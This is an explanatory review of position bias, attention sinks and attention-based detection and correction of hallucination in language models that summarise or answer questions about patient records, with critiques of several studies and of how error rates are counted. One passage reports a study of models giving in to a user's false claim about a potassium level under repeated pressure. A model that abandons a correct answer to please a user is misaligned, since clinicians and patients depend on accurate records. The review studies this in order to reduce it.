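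The test finds only heads that copy word for word. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) notes that it can miss heads that retrieve by meaning. For example, a doctor who asks about blood-pressure drugs needs the lisinopril entry, even if it never uses the words "blood pressure".

When the models invented an answer, their copying heads mostly put their attention weight on the first token of the text. This token is an attention sink, which receives a large share of attention although it carries little information. Sinks arise because softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to 1, so a head that finds no match must still put its weight somewhere. The first token is convenient because every later token can attend to it. *FocuSFT* (2026) describes the sink as functional for this reason, but notes that it uses up attention that could go to relevant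 text. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks also keep the tokens' information from mixing too much as it passes through the layers.

*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) cites measurements on a 15-billion-parameter model that gave the first token 46.7% of its attention on average, and 83% in one layer. The average includes heads that had nothing to fetch at that moment, and a copying head that finds a strong match can attend to that match instead of the first token, so these figures don't mean that every fact loses half its weight.

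A newer design adds a gate that lets a head output almost nothing, so it doesn't need a sink. In the same measurements, the gate cut the first token's share to 4.8%. Rizwan and colleagues trained four tiny models to test whether shrinking the sink also makes a model read its input more evenly, and found that the size of the sink and the position bias changed independently. However, their models had only about a million parameters, and the gate didn't reproduce its known effect on sinks at that size, so the question remains open for models a hospital would use.

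### Why the start and end have an advantage

A transformer's structure favours early text because each token can take in information only from itself and the tokens before it, and the effect builds up over successive layers. Suppose a text has three tokens and each spreads its attention evenly over everything it can see. After one layer, the third token's vector contains one third of each token. But half of the second token's vector now comes from the first token, so when the third token averages all three vectors in the next layer, the first token's share rises to 61%, while the second's falls to 28% and the third's to 11%.

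Real models don't spread their attention evenly, and they carry each token's own vector forward from layer to layer, which weakens the effect. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) nevertheless derives the same tendency mathematically for deep networks. It also describes how methods for encoding the distance between tokens can work against this tendency by making nearby tokens count for more, which helps the text just before the question. Together, the two tendencies put facts in the middle of the record at the greatest disadvantage.

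Training adds to both. In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 from scratch on lists of 64 random items. Models that had to repeat the whole list in any order tended to begin with the first items. Models that had to repeat only the last one to seven items became better at recalling items near the end. GPT-2 models trained on both tasks together recalled the start and end better than the middle. The Llama model still recalled nearly everything, though it began its answers from either end.

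The advantage of the first items seems to depend on the model's architecture as well as the task. T5, an older design in which part of the network can read in both directions, learned to repeat the whole list without favouring the start. When Salvatore and colleagues disrupted the layers that had strong attention sinks, the advantage of the first items disappeared, while recall of the last few items hardly changed. Disrupting whole layers is a crude intervention, and a list of 64 random items is very different from a patient record. Still, training on ordinary text probably requires similar kinds of recall, since the next word usually depends on the last few sentences and only occasionally on something much earlier.

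### The position gap in current models

The position gap is the difference between a model's highest and lowest accuracy when a tester moves the same fact around the input. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly with the fact at the start, 74% with it in the middle and 78% with it at the end, the gap is 6 points.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, published the broadest recent comparison in October 2026. For each question, they put one passage with the answer among 19 randomly chosen ones, in first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or last place. They used 500 questions in each of four languages. These are the gaps in percentage points, without extended reasoning:

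| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (685 billion) | 2.1 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 (1.6 trillion) | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |

Most models did best when the passage was at the start or end, but the gaps were much smaller than the drop of more than 20 points that earlier researchers found in GPT-3.5, which made the problem well known.

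Some of the remaining gap is due to chance, because a position gap can't be negative and random variation pushes it above zero. If position made no difference but a tenth of a model's answers flipped at random between any two positions, the expected gap with 500 questions and five positions would still be about 2.3 points. The English results for the four largest models in the table are therefore hard to distinguish from no bias, while the 6.8-point gap for Qwen3-1.7B is almost certainly real. Qwen3-8B, with a gap of 3.5 points, falls in between.

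Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have less position bias. In their results, the average over the four languages falls from 8.0 points at 1.7 billion parameters to 4.1 at 8 billion (Qwen3-8B), but it is also 4.1 for DeepSeek-V4, which is 200 times as large. A hospital that works in Spanish or Arabic has more reason to test for position bias than the English figures suggest.

Position also matters in multiple-choice exams. When Qwen3-1.7B was given five solved examples but no written reasoning, its accuracy varied by 56.9 points depending on which letter had the right answer. The exam score of such a small model may depend more on the order of the options than on its medical knowledge.

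DeepSeek-V3.2 and V4 gave more even results when they wrote out long reasoning first. Li and colleagues looked at 65 questions on which reasoning helped V3.2. In 25, the version without reasoning had failed to resolve conflicting passages, and in 18 it had not picked out the most relevant passage. They could not explain the other 22. Reasoning may therefore help mainly by sorting out competing statements, which would be useful for patient records. But both models are far too large for most hospitals, and small models often do worse on clinical text when they reason at length.

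The test is also easier than finding a fact in a real record. Twenty short passages probably total a few thousand tokens, and random passages seldom contain anything that looks like the answer.

Summarising a record is different, because the model has to choose what to include without a question to guide it. *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (Wan, Vig and colleagues, 2024) found that models summarised the beginnings and ends of documents faithfully and neglected the middle. Moving important documents to the middle made the summaries less faithful. *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025) compared the passages that models cited as evidence with those behind human-approved summaries. The models drew too little from the middle, although in most of the datasets the right evidence was spread evenly. A one-page summary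 of ten years of kidney disease could omit facts from the middle of the record for the same reason.

### Basu's test on Stanford records

The best-known claim about position bias in real patient records comes from Basu, who used the MedAlign dataset. To build it, Fleming and colleagues asked 15 clinicians from seven specialties what they would want an AI assistant to do with a patient record. The clinicians wrote 983 different instructions without a particular patient in mind, about two thirds of which asked for information from the record or a summary of it. A search program then matched instructions to records. For 303 of the instructions, a clinician read the matched record and wrote a reference answer. Other clinicians then judged the answers of six models from 2023. GPT-4 with a 32,000-token window got 60.1% right, and Vicuna-13B, the best open-weight model tested, got 35.0%.

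In his first experiment, published in August 2026, Basu located the reference answers in the patients' histories and divided each history into tenths. He had results from six models for each of the 366 answers he located, or 2,196 in total. Accuracy was highest, at 59.5%, when the answer lay 20 to 30% of the way through the history, and lowest, at 37.6%, at 70 to 80%. He presents this 21.9-point difference as evidence that models lose facts in the middle of records.

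The best and worst tenths don't fit that explanation well, because both lie outside the middle, which Basu defines as the stretch from 30 to 70%. Average accuracy was only 2.0 points lower in the middle (43.2%) than elsewhere (45.2%).

Because Basu didn't move any facts, some tenths may contain harder questions. He also scored free-text answers by how many words they shared with the reference, so a wrong answer can count as right if it repeats the drug's name.

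A more basic problem is that four of the six models could process only 2,048 tokens, including the question and the answer. Fleming and colleagues filled this space from the end of the record, keeping the most recent entries. The limit left room for fewer than 1,800 tokens of the record, which is less than the last fifth of even the shortest one (9,390 tokens). If Basu used the published answers, as his description suggests, these four models received no facts from either the best-scoring or the worst-scoring tenth of the record, except those repeated in a later note.

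The 32,000-token version of GPT-4 could read only 19.6% of the records in full. The sixth system, another version of GPT-4, received whole records, but in pieces of about 30,000 tokens, so a fact from the middle of the history could come at the start of a piece. Basu reports that all six systems show the same curve. This strongly suggests that the curve comes from the questions, because a model cannot have a position bias across text it never received.

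The 21.9-point gap between the best and worst tenths could also be due to chance. Basu's 95% confidence intervals are 46.3 to 71.0% for the best tenth and 23.2 to 52.5% for the worst. A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard errors are 6.3 and 7.5 points, or 6.9 on average. If ten groups have the same true accuracy and independent errors of that size, the best and worst will differ by an average of 3.08 standard errors, or about 21 points, which is close to the gap Basu found.

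The best tenth minus the worst is positive in any sample, even a completely random one, so Basu's interval for that gap, 17.7 to 45.2 points, doesn't rule out chance just because it lies well above zero. Basu also reports that 67.8% of the answers lie between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the history, which he treats as the danger zone, but an even spread would put 80% there.

The same dataset offers better evidence that shortening the input lowers accuracy. On the 259 questions that got past the content filter, GPT-4 was right 69.9% of the time with a 32,000-token window and 52.5% with a 2,048-token one. That 17-point drop, with most of the record missing, is far larger than any gap in Li and colleagues' table. The 32,000-token version did about as well on long records as on short ones. It answered 72.1% of questions correctly in the shortest quarter of records and 72.6% in the longest,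 although it received less than a third of the text in the longest quarter. Many of the questions were probably about recent events.

*“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital*, a study from Lausanne University Hospital, came closer to a controlled test by planting facts in real documents. The researchers added two sentences to half of 500 French discharge letters. One, a quarter of the way through, said that the dinosaur is called Jackson, and the other, three quarters of the way through, said that Jackson is purple. When asked for the dinosaur's colour, Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.8 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and false answers. A small local model can therefore connect two separate facts in a hospital letter.

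But the letters were only 1,000 to 3,000 words long, the sentences were always in the same positions, and the letters mentioned no other dinosaur that could be confused with the answer. A harder version would place a penicillin allergy at five depths in records of 78,000 tokens, some of which would also contain an old "no known allergies" note.

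## Whether uneven attention explains hallucination

The idea that models hallucinate because their attention falls on the wrong text combines three claims that need different evidence. The weakest is that attention patterns differ between hallucinated and correct answers, which researchers can check by comparing the attention weights. A stronger claim is that the patterns predict hallucination, which researchers can test by checking whether a program given only those weights can pick out the hallucinated answers in a new set. The strongest is that poor attention causes hallucination. To test this, researchers have to change only the attention and see whether the model makes fewer false statements.

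Attention can predict a hallucination without causing it. Suppose a doctor asks the model about a patient's allergies and the record doesn't mention any. The model may spread its attention thinly because nothing in the record matches, and then write "no known allergies" because that phrase is common in medical notes. The thin attention would be a good warning sign, but changing it couldn't supply the information missing from the record.

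There is fair evidence that attention differs between right and wrong answers, and that the difference predicts some of the wrong ones. The evidence that this difference causes wrong answers is narrower and comes mainly from models that process images.

### Measures of attention

The most direct measure is the share of attention on a marked passage, which is the sum of the attention weights on its tokens. Someone has to mark the passage first, so researchers often use the whole source text instead. In *AgenticSum*, Piya and Beheshti (2026) calculate the share of attention on the source note for every word of a summary and average it over the attention heads.

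A related measure, the lookback ratio, compares attention on the input with attention on the answer so far. *LEMON* (2026) describes a version that divides the average attention per input token by the sum of that average and the average per answer token. This ratio can be low even when most of the attention is on the input. For example, if a 1,000-token record gets 80% of the attention and the first 10 tokens of the answer get 20%, the averages are 0.0008 and 0.02, and the ratio is about 0.04.

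Entropy and the Gini index measure how concentrated the weights are. To calculate entropy, a program multiplies each weight by its natural logarithm, adds up the results and reverses the sign. For the Gini index, it sorts the N weights from smallest to largest and calculates

2 × (1·x₁ + 2·x₂ + … + N·x_N) / (N × sum of the weights) − (N + 1) / N

For the weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, the sum in the first bracket is 3.4, and the index is 2 × 3.4 / 4 − 5/4 = 0.45. Equal weights give an index of 0.

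| Weights on allergy, date, full stop, comma | Share on allergy | Entropy | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.94 | 0.45 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.45 |

Entropy and the Gini index can be the same whether the model concentrates on the allergy or on a full stop, so they can't detect uneven attention in the sense used here, where the evidence gets little weight. Researchers also disagree about whether concentrated or spread-out attention signals a problem. *What are Models Thinking about?* (2025) suggests that very concentrated attention may lead to hallucination, while *From Attribution to Abstention* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) treats thinly spread attention as the warning sign.

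Text length also affects these measures. The highest possible entropy is 1.39 for four tokens and 11.3 for 78,000, so entropy can rise just because attention is spread over more tokens. Attention sinks also affect the measures by taking up weight that has nothing to do with the content. *Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations* (2025) addresses this by dividing each token's weight by the total weight on the retrieved text, which excludes the weight on everything else.

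### How attention differs in wrong answers

The most direct medical comparison comes from models that answer questions about images. In *MAGIC*, Acharya, Oli and colleagues (2026) measured how unevenly each attention head distributed its attention, using one Gini index for the image tokens and another for the question tokens. When MedGemma-4B hallucinated, it tended to spread its attention more evenly over the image and concentrate on fewer words of the question. In one head, the question index averaged 0.877 in hallucinated answers and 0.828 in the others. In another, the image index averaged 0.929 in hallucinated answers and 0.946 in the others.

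More unequal attention to the image went with better answers, probably because the evidence is often in a small part of the picture. The differences were much smaller in LLaVA-Med-7B. For attention to the question, they were 0.003 to 0.011, compared with 0.035 to 0.049 in MedGemma. These figures come from the five heads with the most statistically significant differences, so a typical head would show smaller differences.

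Text-only results are less clear. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) examined Llama-3.1-8B's answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. It found a substantial difference between correct and hallucinated answers only in the attention on the two tokens just before the one being generated. TruthfulQA questions come without a source document, so this result can't show whether a model overlooked evidence.

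Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Shadows in the Attention*, tested six open-weight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Falcon 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They lengthened the input over 15 rounds by adding passages to TruthfulQA questions. One series of passages was relevant but contained subtle errors, and the other was irrelevant or misleading. With irrelevant passages, the share of answers flagged as hallucinated rose from 88–96% after one round to 100% after five. With relevant ones, it started at 78–90% and ended at 90–92%. Attention entropy also rose. Wei and colleagues conclude that the models' attention eventually "locks" into a new pattern, after which hallucinations are hard to correct.

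The published numbers don't support this conclusion. From the seventh round on, all six models score exactly 0.8228 for how closely their answers match the reference answers when they are given relevant passages. Six models are unlikely to write answers that score the same to four decimal places, so the scoring program probably counted the added passages as part of the answers. If so, the hallucination rates partly measure the passages as well as the models' answers.

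The attention measures have similar problems. One compares the ranking of attention weights before and after the added text. In every published round, its values are identical for the two Qwen models and identical for the two Llama models. Each pair splits text into the same tokens, so the measure probably reflects the length of the text. The supposed sign of locking, a value of about 0.69 on another measure, is the maximum that measure can reach (the natural logarithm of 2), and the value was already above 0.67 after one passage.

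### How well attention predicts hallucination

Acharya and colleagues also tested whether their Gini indices can detect hallucinated answers. They trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to combine the indices from all the heads it used into one probability that an answer is hallucinated. The usual score for such a detector is AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen hallucinated answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. The datasets contain questions about radiology images (VQA-RAD), pathology images (PathVQA) and endoscopy images (Kvasir).

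| AUROC | LLaVA-Med-7B: VQA-RAD | PathVQA | Kvasir | MedGemma-4B: VQA-RAD | PathVQA | Kvasir |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttenEigen | 0.672 | 0.850 | 0.889 | 0.631 | 0.791 | 0.714 |
| LaplacianEigen | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.891 | 0.648 | 0.813 | 0.773 |
| AttenFull | 0.708 | 0.870 | 0.818 | 0.671 | 0.822 | 0.818 |
| AttenVisual | 0.705 | 0.855 | 0.831 | 0.692 | 0.826 | 0.831 |
| MAGIC | 0.723 | 0.857 | 0.894 | 0.694 | 0.834 | 0.846 |

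MAGIC scored highest in five of the six comparisons, but by at most about 0.015. All four competing methods also use attention weights. Two summarize the whole attention pattern mathematically, and two use versions of the lookback ratio. The results are therefore good evidence that attention contains information about hallucination in these models, but weak evidence that the Gini index captures it better than other measures.

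The detectors may also be picking up omissions. Acharya and colleagues labelled an answer as hallucinated if it scored below 1 on GREEN, an automatic measure developed for radiology reports. GREEN lowers the score for missing findings as well as false ones, so some of these answers probably contain omissions but no false statements.

Detectors of this kind can fail on long texts. *AggTruth* (2025) describes Lookback Lens, the original detector based on the lookback ratio, as competitive even on tasks it wasn't trained for. But *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) found that Lookback Lens did worst of the methods tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with an F1 score of 0 on summaries. Hallucinated words are rare, and the detector had learned to label nearly everything as correct. It also struggled with longer inputs, which suggests it may do poorly on long patient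 records.

### Predicting hallucination in clinical text

Yan and colleagues tested attention on documents closer to patient records. Two models summarised 1,603 radiology reports and 1,662 online consultations between patients and doctors, only 257 of which included an image. For every word the model wrote, the researchers averaged the attention weights over all layers and heads, added them up within each source sentence, and kept the largest total. They combined these totals into a score for each sentence of the summary. A low score means that no source sentence received a large share of the attention.

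Claude Opus 4.6, a commercial model from Anthropic, rated about 38% of the sentences from each model as unsupported or only partly supported. The attention score identified these sentences with an AUROC of 0.767 for HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a medical model. Withholding the lowest-scoring fifth of sentences raised the share that were fully supported from 61.7% to 72.6%. For Qwen3-8B, a general model, the best of six ways of combining the attention weights had an AUROC of only 0.586, and the other five scored between 0.39 and 0.52.

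A much simpler method did about as well or better, scoring 0.764 for HuatuoGPT and 0.697 for Qwen3-8B. It uses a small separate model to compare each summary sentence with the source sentences by meaning. Yan and colleagues suggest that medical fine-tuning made HuatuoGPT's attention more informative. But HuatuoGPT was built on Qwen2.5-VL, an older model that can also read images, so it differs from Qwen3-8B in more than medical training.

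Their data also suggest that misplaced attention can't explain most of these errors. HuatuoGPT's attention pointed to the right source sentences for 2,477 of its 3,000 summary sentences, but about 37% of those, or roughly 900, were not fully supported. Of the other 523 sentences, about 300 were not fully supported. Attention was therefore in the right place for about three quarters of the faulty sentences, at least by this averaged measure. Many were only partly wrong, such as a sentence that draws on the right finding but adds an unsupported detail. *Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations* reports a similar pattern in general text, where models often identify the relevant words but give them too little probability when writing the answer.

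Piya and Beheshti used attention in a system that summarises hospital stays from MIMIC-IV. The system flags and rewrites a sentence if a language model classifies it as unsupported or if too little attention went to the source note. In a survey about three clinical notes, 23 people rated the severity of hallucination at 3.7 to 4.1 out of 5 for the first drafts and at 1.9 to 2.1 for the rewritten summaries. The improvement is large, but the main results don't separate the effect of the attention signal from that of the language model's check, so either could be responsible.

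The same system uses another attention score to decide which sentences of the note to keep, but the formula as printed can't distinguish between them. It adds up all the attention weights within a sentence and divides by the number of heads and tokens. Each token's weights sum to 1, so every sentence gets a score of 1.

### Whether attention weights explain an answer

Researchers argued about what attention weights mean before today's large language models existed. In 2019, Jain and Wallace showed in *Attention is not Explanation* that very different attention weights could lead a text classifier to the same prediction. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith changed the weights in trained classifiers and found them an unreliable guide to which words mattered. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a model's learned weights aren't meaningless just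 because other weights are possible.

The four-token example about potassium shows how both sides can be right. The tokens "was" and the comma both have the value (0, 0). If the comma's query moved the 0.09 weight on the comma to "was", the attention pattern would change but the result would not. Moving 0.09 from "5.9" to the comma would change the result, because "5.9" has the value (0, 1). A weight affects the output only through the value it multiplies and what later layers do with the result. Researchers therefore need to intervene in the model to find out whether its attention causes an error.

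### Changing attention in models that read images

In *Mitigating Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Attention Imbalance Rectification*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) make the clearest case that uneven attention helps cause hallucination. They studied models that describe photographs and sometimes mention objects that aren't there. To find the attention heads involved, they removed one head at a time from LLaVA-1.5-7B and measured how much less likely the false words became. The 20 heads with the largest effect gave text 5.1 times as much attention as the image, compared with 1.5 times for the 20 with the smallest effect and an average of 2.4 times across all heads.

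The method, Attention Imbalance Rectification, then changes the weights in the 20 most influential heads while the model writes. When text gets too much attention, the software multiplies the weights on text by 0.1 and those on the image by 3.5. If a head gave 84% of its weight to text and 16% to the image, the new weights are 0.084 and 0.56, so the image gets almost seven times as much weight as the text. A second step moves the weights towards their average.

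For LLaVA-1.5, the share of descriptions with at least one nonexistent object fell from 51.8% to 28.8%. Reallocation alone lowered it to 32.1%, and the second step alone lowered it to 48.6%. The F1 score rose from 0.83 to 0.86, which suggests that the model didn't simply mention fewer objects. The paper's headline reduction of up to 35.1% comes from MiniGPT-4, where the rate was 32.8% with the next best method and 21.3% with this one, about half the unmodified model's 43.0%.

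Changing the attention weights reduced hallucination, which is evidence that attention can cause it. But all four models date from 2023, and the photographs show everyday scenes. The new weights in the example sum to 0.64 instead of 1. Unless the software rescales them, the method also weakens the attention heads' output, which could account for part of the improvement.

In *CRAFT*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) showed medical models an image together with a sentence that contradicted it, such as a note pointing away from pneumonia next to an X-ray that clearly showed it. To find the heads responsible for the sentence's effect, they copied internal values from a run without the misleading sentence into a run with it, and switched heads off one by one. They then switched off a small set, fewer than 1% of all heads, and compared the results with those from changing random heads.

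Hulu-Med 4B followed the misleading sentence in 44.6% of radiology cases when the sentence came before the question. Switching off the selected heads reduced this to 14.4%, while switching off the same number of random heads reduced it to 40.8%. Switching off the selected heads turned only 0.5% of the answers to ordinary questions from right to wrong. Hulu-Med 14B followed the sentence less often to begin with, and its rate fell from 10.6% to 6.9%. The method worked less well on the 4B model when the sentence came just before the answer, reducing the rate from 98.2% to 70.3%.

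Zhu and colleagues also masked the important part of each image, so that the right answer was "unknown". On one dataset, Hulu-Med 4B answered "unknown" 37.9% of the time. Switching off a different set of six heads raised this to 65.2%, while switching off random heads raised it to 45.5%. Some attention heads therefore contribute to answers that go beyond the evidence.

However, switching off a head removes everything it contributes, so this experiment can't show that the head's attention weights were the problem. In the misleading-sentence test, the internal values reflected the contradiction several layers before they best predicted a wrong answer, so the model followed the sentence even though that information was available. *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) used a similar copying technique and found heads that reduce hallucination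 as well as heads that cause it, so a general reduction in attention to text could also do harm. Results from copying internal values apply only to the setup tested, a limit that *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) also stresses.

### When detection doesn't allow correction

A signal that predicts hallucination may be useless for preventing it. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested this in three medical models (BioMistral-7B, Meditron-7B and PMC-LLaMA-7B) and the general model Llama-3.1-8B. They studied neurons rather than attention. Neurons are the units in the other main part of each layer, which processes each token's vector separately. A probe, again a logistic regression, used the neurons' activity just before the model began its answer to predict whether the answer would be wrong. Its AUROC ranged from 0.767 for PMC-LLaMA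 to 0.863 for Llama.

The medical models' scores are inflated because they apparently combine very different kinds of questions. Meditron got 73% of the medical exam questions wrong but only about 10% of the questions about research abstracts. A probe that detected only the kind of question would reach an AUROC of about 0.76, and Meditron's probe reached 0.80. On the MedQA exam questions alone, it reached only 0.58. The result for Llama is more convincing, at 0.79 on MedQA alone.

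Vankadaru and colleagues then changed the activity of the most informative neurons while the model answered. This had hardly more effect than changing random neurons, and larger changes didn't make the answers more accurate. None of the 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant benefit. A few of these tests had fewer than 50 hallucinated answers and could easily have missed an effect, but the larger tests showed no significant benefit either. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that shifting internal values in the direction found by a probe didn't correct a single hallucination in 42 settings across seven general models of up to 7 billion parameters.

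These failures don't contradict the results on images, because the researchers changed different parts of different models. Both studies also changed only one layer at a time. The failures do show that a high detection score, including MAGIC's, is not evidence that changing the same signal would help.

Steering has worked on text-only clinical documents for one kind of error, accepting a user's false claim about the record. In *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering*, Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues (2026) gave models 200 discharge summaries reconstructed from MIMIC-IV and asked a question about each. They then insisted on a false answer, for example that a potassium level was 6.2 when the record gives 4.2, and pressed harder over four further messages. The steering shifts the output of selected attention heads, but only when a detector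 finds a false claim or pressure in the user's message.

The unmodified MedGemma-1.5-4B gave in at some point in 570 of 600 such conversations. With steering, it held out longer in 551 and gave in earlier in 12. Gemma-3-12B with steering held out longer in 487 and gave in earlier in 48. Steering hardly changed the answers to ordinary questions. However, in a separate test of 100 requests to correct a mistake, the steered MedGemma twice rejected information that was in the record.

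This effect is larger than any in the neuron studies, and it comes from models small enough for a hospital to run. But it concerns resistance to false claims by the user. If a model first gives the right potassium level and then abandons it, the error doesn't come from overlooking the level. Tripathi and colleagues also changed what the heads passed on without changing the attention weights.

None of these experiments changed the attention weights on a text-only patient record and counted the hallucinations. The method that worked for photographs doesn't transfer easily because it treats the image as the evidence and the text as the distraction. In a patient record, the evidence and the distraction are both text, and the same entry can be either, depending on the question. To move attention to the penicillin entry, the software would first have to identify it as the entry that contains the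 answer. In an experiment, researchers can mark the relevant passages themselves, and developers can do the same during training.

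## Counting false and missing statements

Published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting such studies. The studies differ in their models, their tasks and how they count errors. To calculate a rate, researchers must choose a unit (the whole answer, the sentence or the single claim), a reference to check it against, and a grader. Some also grade how much harm each error could do. These choices can change the rate several-fold for the same answers.

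### One summary, several rates

Suppose a model summarises the invented record like this.

> The patient takes a drug for blood pressure. Doctors stopped lisinopril in January 2024 because potassium was 5.9. The patient now takes amlodipine 10 mg. The patient has a fever, a cough and pneumonia.

The record gives the amlodipine dose as 5 mg, so the summary contains one hallucination. A grader could split the summary into ten claims. The second sentence alone has four: doctors stopped lisinopril, they stopped it in January 2024, potassium was 5.9, and the potassium level was the reason they stopped it.

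| Unit | Total | Containing a false statement | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole summary | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Sentence | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| Claim | 10 | 1 | 10% |

A hospital can use the rate per summary to estimate how many summaries a doctor would have to correct. The rate per claim is fairer when summaries differ in length, but padding lowers it. If the model added ten true but unnecessary claims, the rate would fall to 5% even though the dose would still be wrong.

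The summary also leaves out the penicillin allergy, and none of these rates reflects that. An omission rate needs a different total, because the missing fact isn't in the summary. If a doctor lists five facts that the summary should contain and only the allergy is missing, the rate is 20%. If the grader counts sentences in the record instead, two of the seven (about the swollen face and the allergy) are relevant and missing, so the rate is 29%. In a real record, with thousands of sentences that no summary needs, the same omission would give a rate near zero.

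A rate is hard to interpret if its denominator is unclear. *Performance Gaps and Optimization Strategies in Chinese Medical Large Language Models* (2026), which examined ten models tested in 2024, sensibly defines the omission rate as the share of required points that an answer lacks. But the "96.3% omission rate" in its abstract is the share of errors in complex reasoning that were omissions (858 of 891). The paper also gives 891 as the total number of answers in that category, so readers can't tell how often the models left something out.

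### Clinicians as graders

The 1.47% at the bottom of the published range comes from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025). The researchers all worked for Tortus AI, whose product writes notes from recorded consultations. They ran 18 experiments with different instructions and workflows, each on 25 consultations, which produced 450 notes. Most of the consultations were mock visits to a family doctor. The notes came mostly from a 2023 version of GPT-4, which is not an open-weight model.

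Two doctors compared each sentence of a note with the transcript and marked the sentence as a hallucination if the transcript didn't support it. They also marked each clinically relevant sentence in the transcript that the note had left out. A senior clinician settled disagreements. The doctors graded an error as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and as minor otherwise.

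| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 191 | 1,712 |
| Counted out of | 12,999 note sentences | 49,590 transcript sentences |
| Rate | 1.47% | 3.45% |
| Average per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Major errors | 84 (44%) | 286 (17%) |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

An average note had nine times as many omissions as hallucinations. The two rates make omissions look only a little over twice as common because they have different denominators. Asgari and colleagues stress that hallucinations are more dangerous because a larger share of them were major. That is true of a single error, but judging by the averages, a note was still more than three times as likely to have a major omission as a major hallucination.

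A rate of 1.47% per sentence also understates the risk for a doctor who signs whole notes. If the 191 false sentences had been spread randomly across the notes, about 35% of the notes would have contained at least one. The real share is probably lower because the errors were concentrated. One experiment, in which GPT-4 extracted a list of facts and then wrote the note from it, produced 54 hallucinations in 25 notes. The 1.47% is therefore an average over good and bad configurations and doesn't describe any single system. It also seems to include 25 notes that clinicians wrote for comparison.

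Of the 191 hallucinations, 82 were fabrications and 56 were negations, which deny something clinically relevant. Another 33 mixed up unrelated topics, and 20 gave a cause that the transcript didn't support. Negations worried the researchers most, because they often appeared in the treatment plan and contradicted what the doctor had said.

For major errors, the framework adds a five-level scale of harm based on the severity of the injury and the number of patients affected. A short-lived minor injury to one patient is "minor", the death of one patient is "major", and several deaths are "catastrophic". The researchers then combine the level of harm with how often the error occurs, from "very low" (under 1%) to "very high" (over 90%). The missing penicillin allergy would rank high for harm even if such omissions were rare.

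But 25 notes are too few to show that an error is rare. The best experiment had no major omissions. Even if the true rate were 11%, a sample of 25 notes would contain none about one time in twenty, so this result can't establish a rate below 1%.

Few studies grade harm. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review by Bednarczyk and colleagues in which only one of 30 studies of medical summaries analysed risks to patients. *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) has since adapted FMECA, an engineering method for ranking the ways a system can fail, for generated clinical text. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a study of stroke treatment, used a simpler three-point harm scale and reported hallucinations and omissions separately.

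### Whether clinical inference counts as hallucination

Asgari and colleagues' rules would count the inference that lisinopril probably raised the patient's potassium as a hallucination. *Beyond Literal Summarization*, published in April 2026 by Augnito, which sells clinical documentation software, argues that rules this strict do not fit the purpose of a medical note. Doctors write notes to interpret what a patient tells them, and a note without any inference would often lack a diagnosis.

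Augnito generated notes from 100 conversations between doctors and patients and used a language model as a judge to check each claim in the notes. The judge marked an average of 35.2% of claims as hallucinated when told to accept only what someone had explicitly said. Augnito then told it to accept paraphrases and reasonable clinical inferences, and gave it access to medical vocabularies. The rate fell to 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human annotators found.

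Much of the drop is justified. The strict judge had rejected "emesis" because the patient said "vomiting", and lisinopril because the patient used its brand name, Zestril. It also rejected a diagnosis of peptic ulcer, although the patient had burning stomach pain, had taken ibuprofen daily for six months and had a father who had ulcers, and the doctor had ordered a test for ulcer-causing bacteria. If developers train or choose models by a score that penalises such inferences, those models may leave out useful diagnoses.

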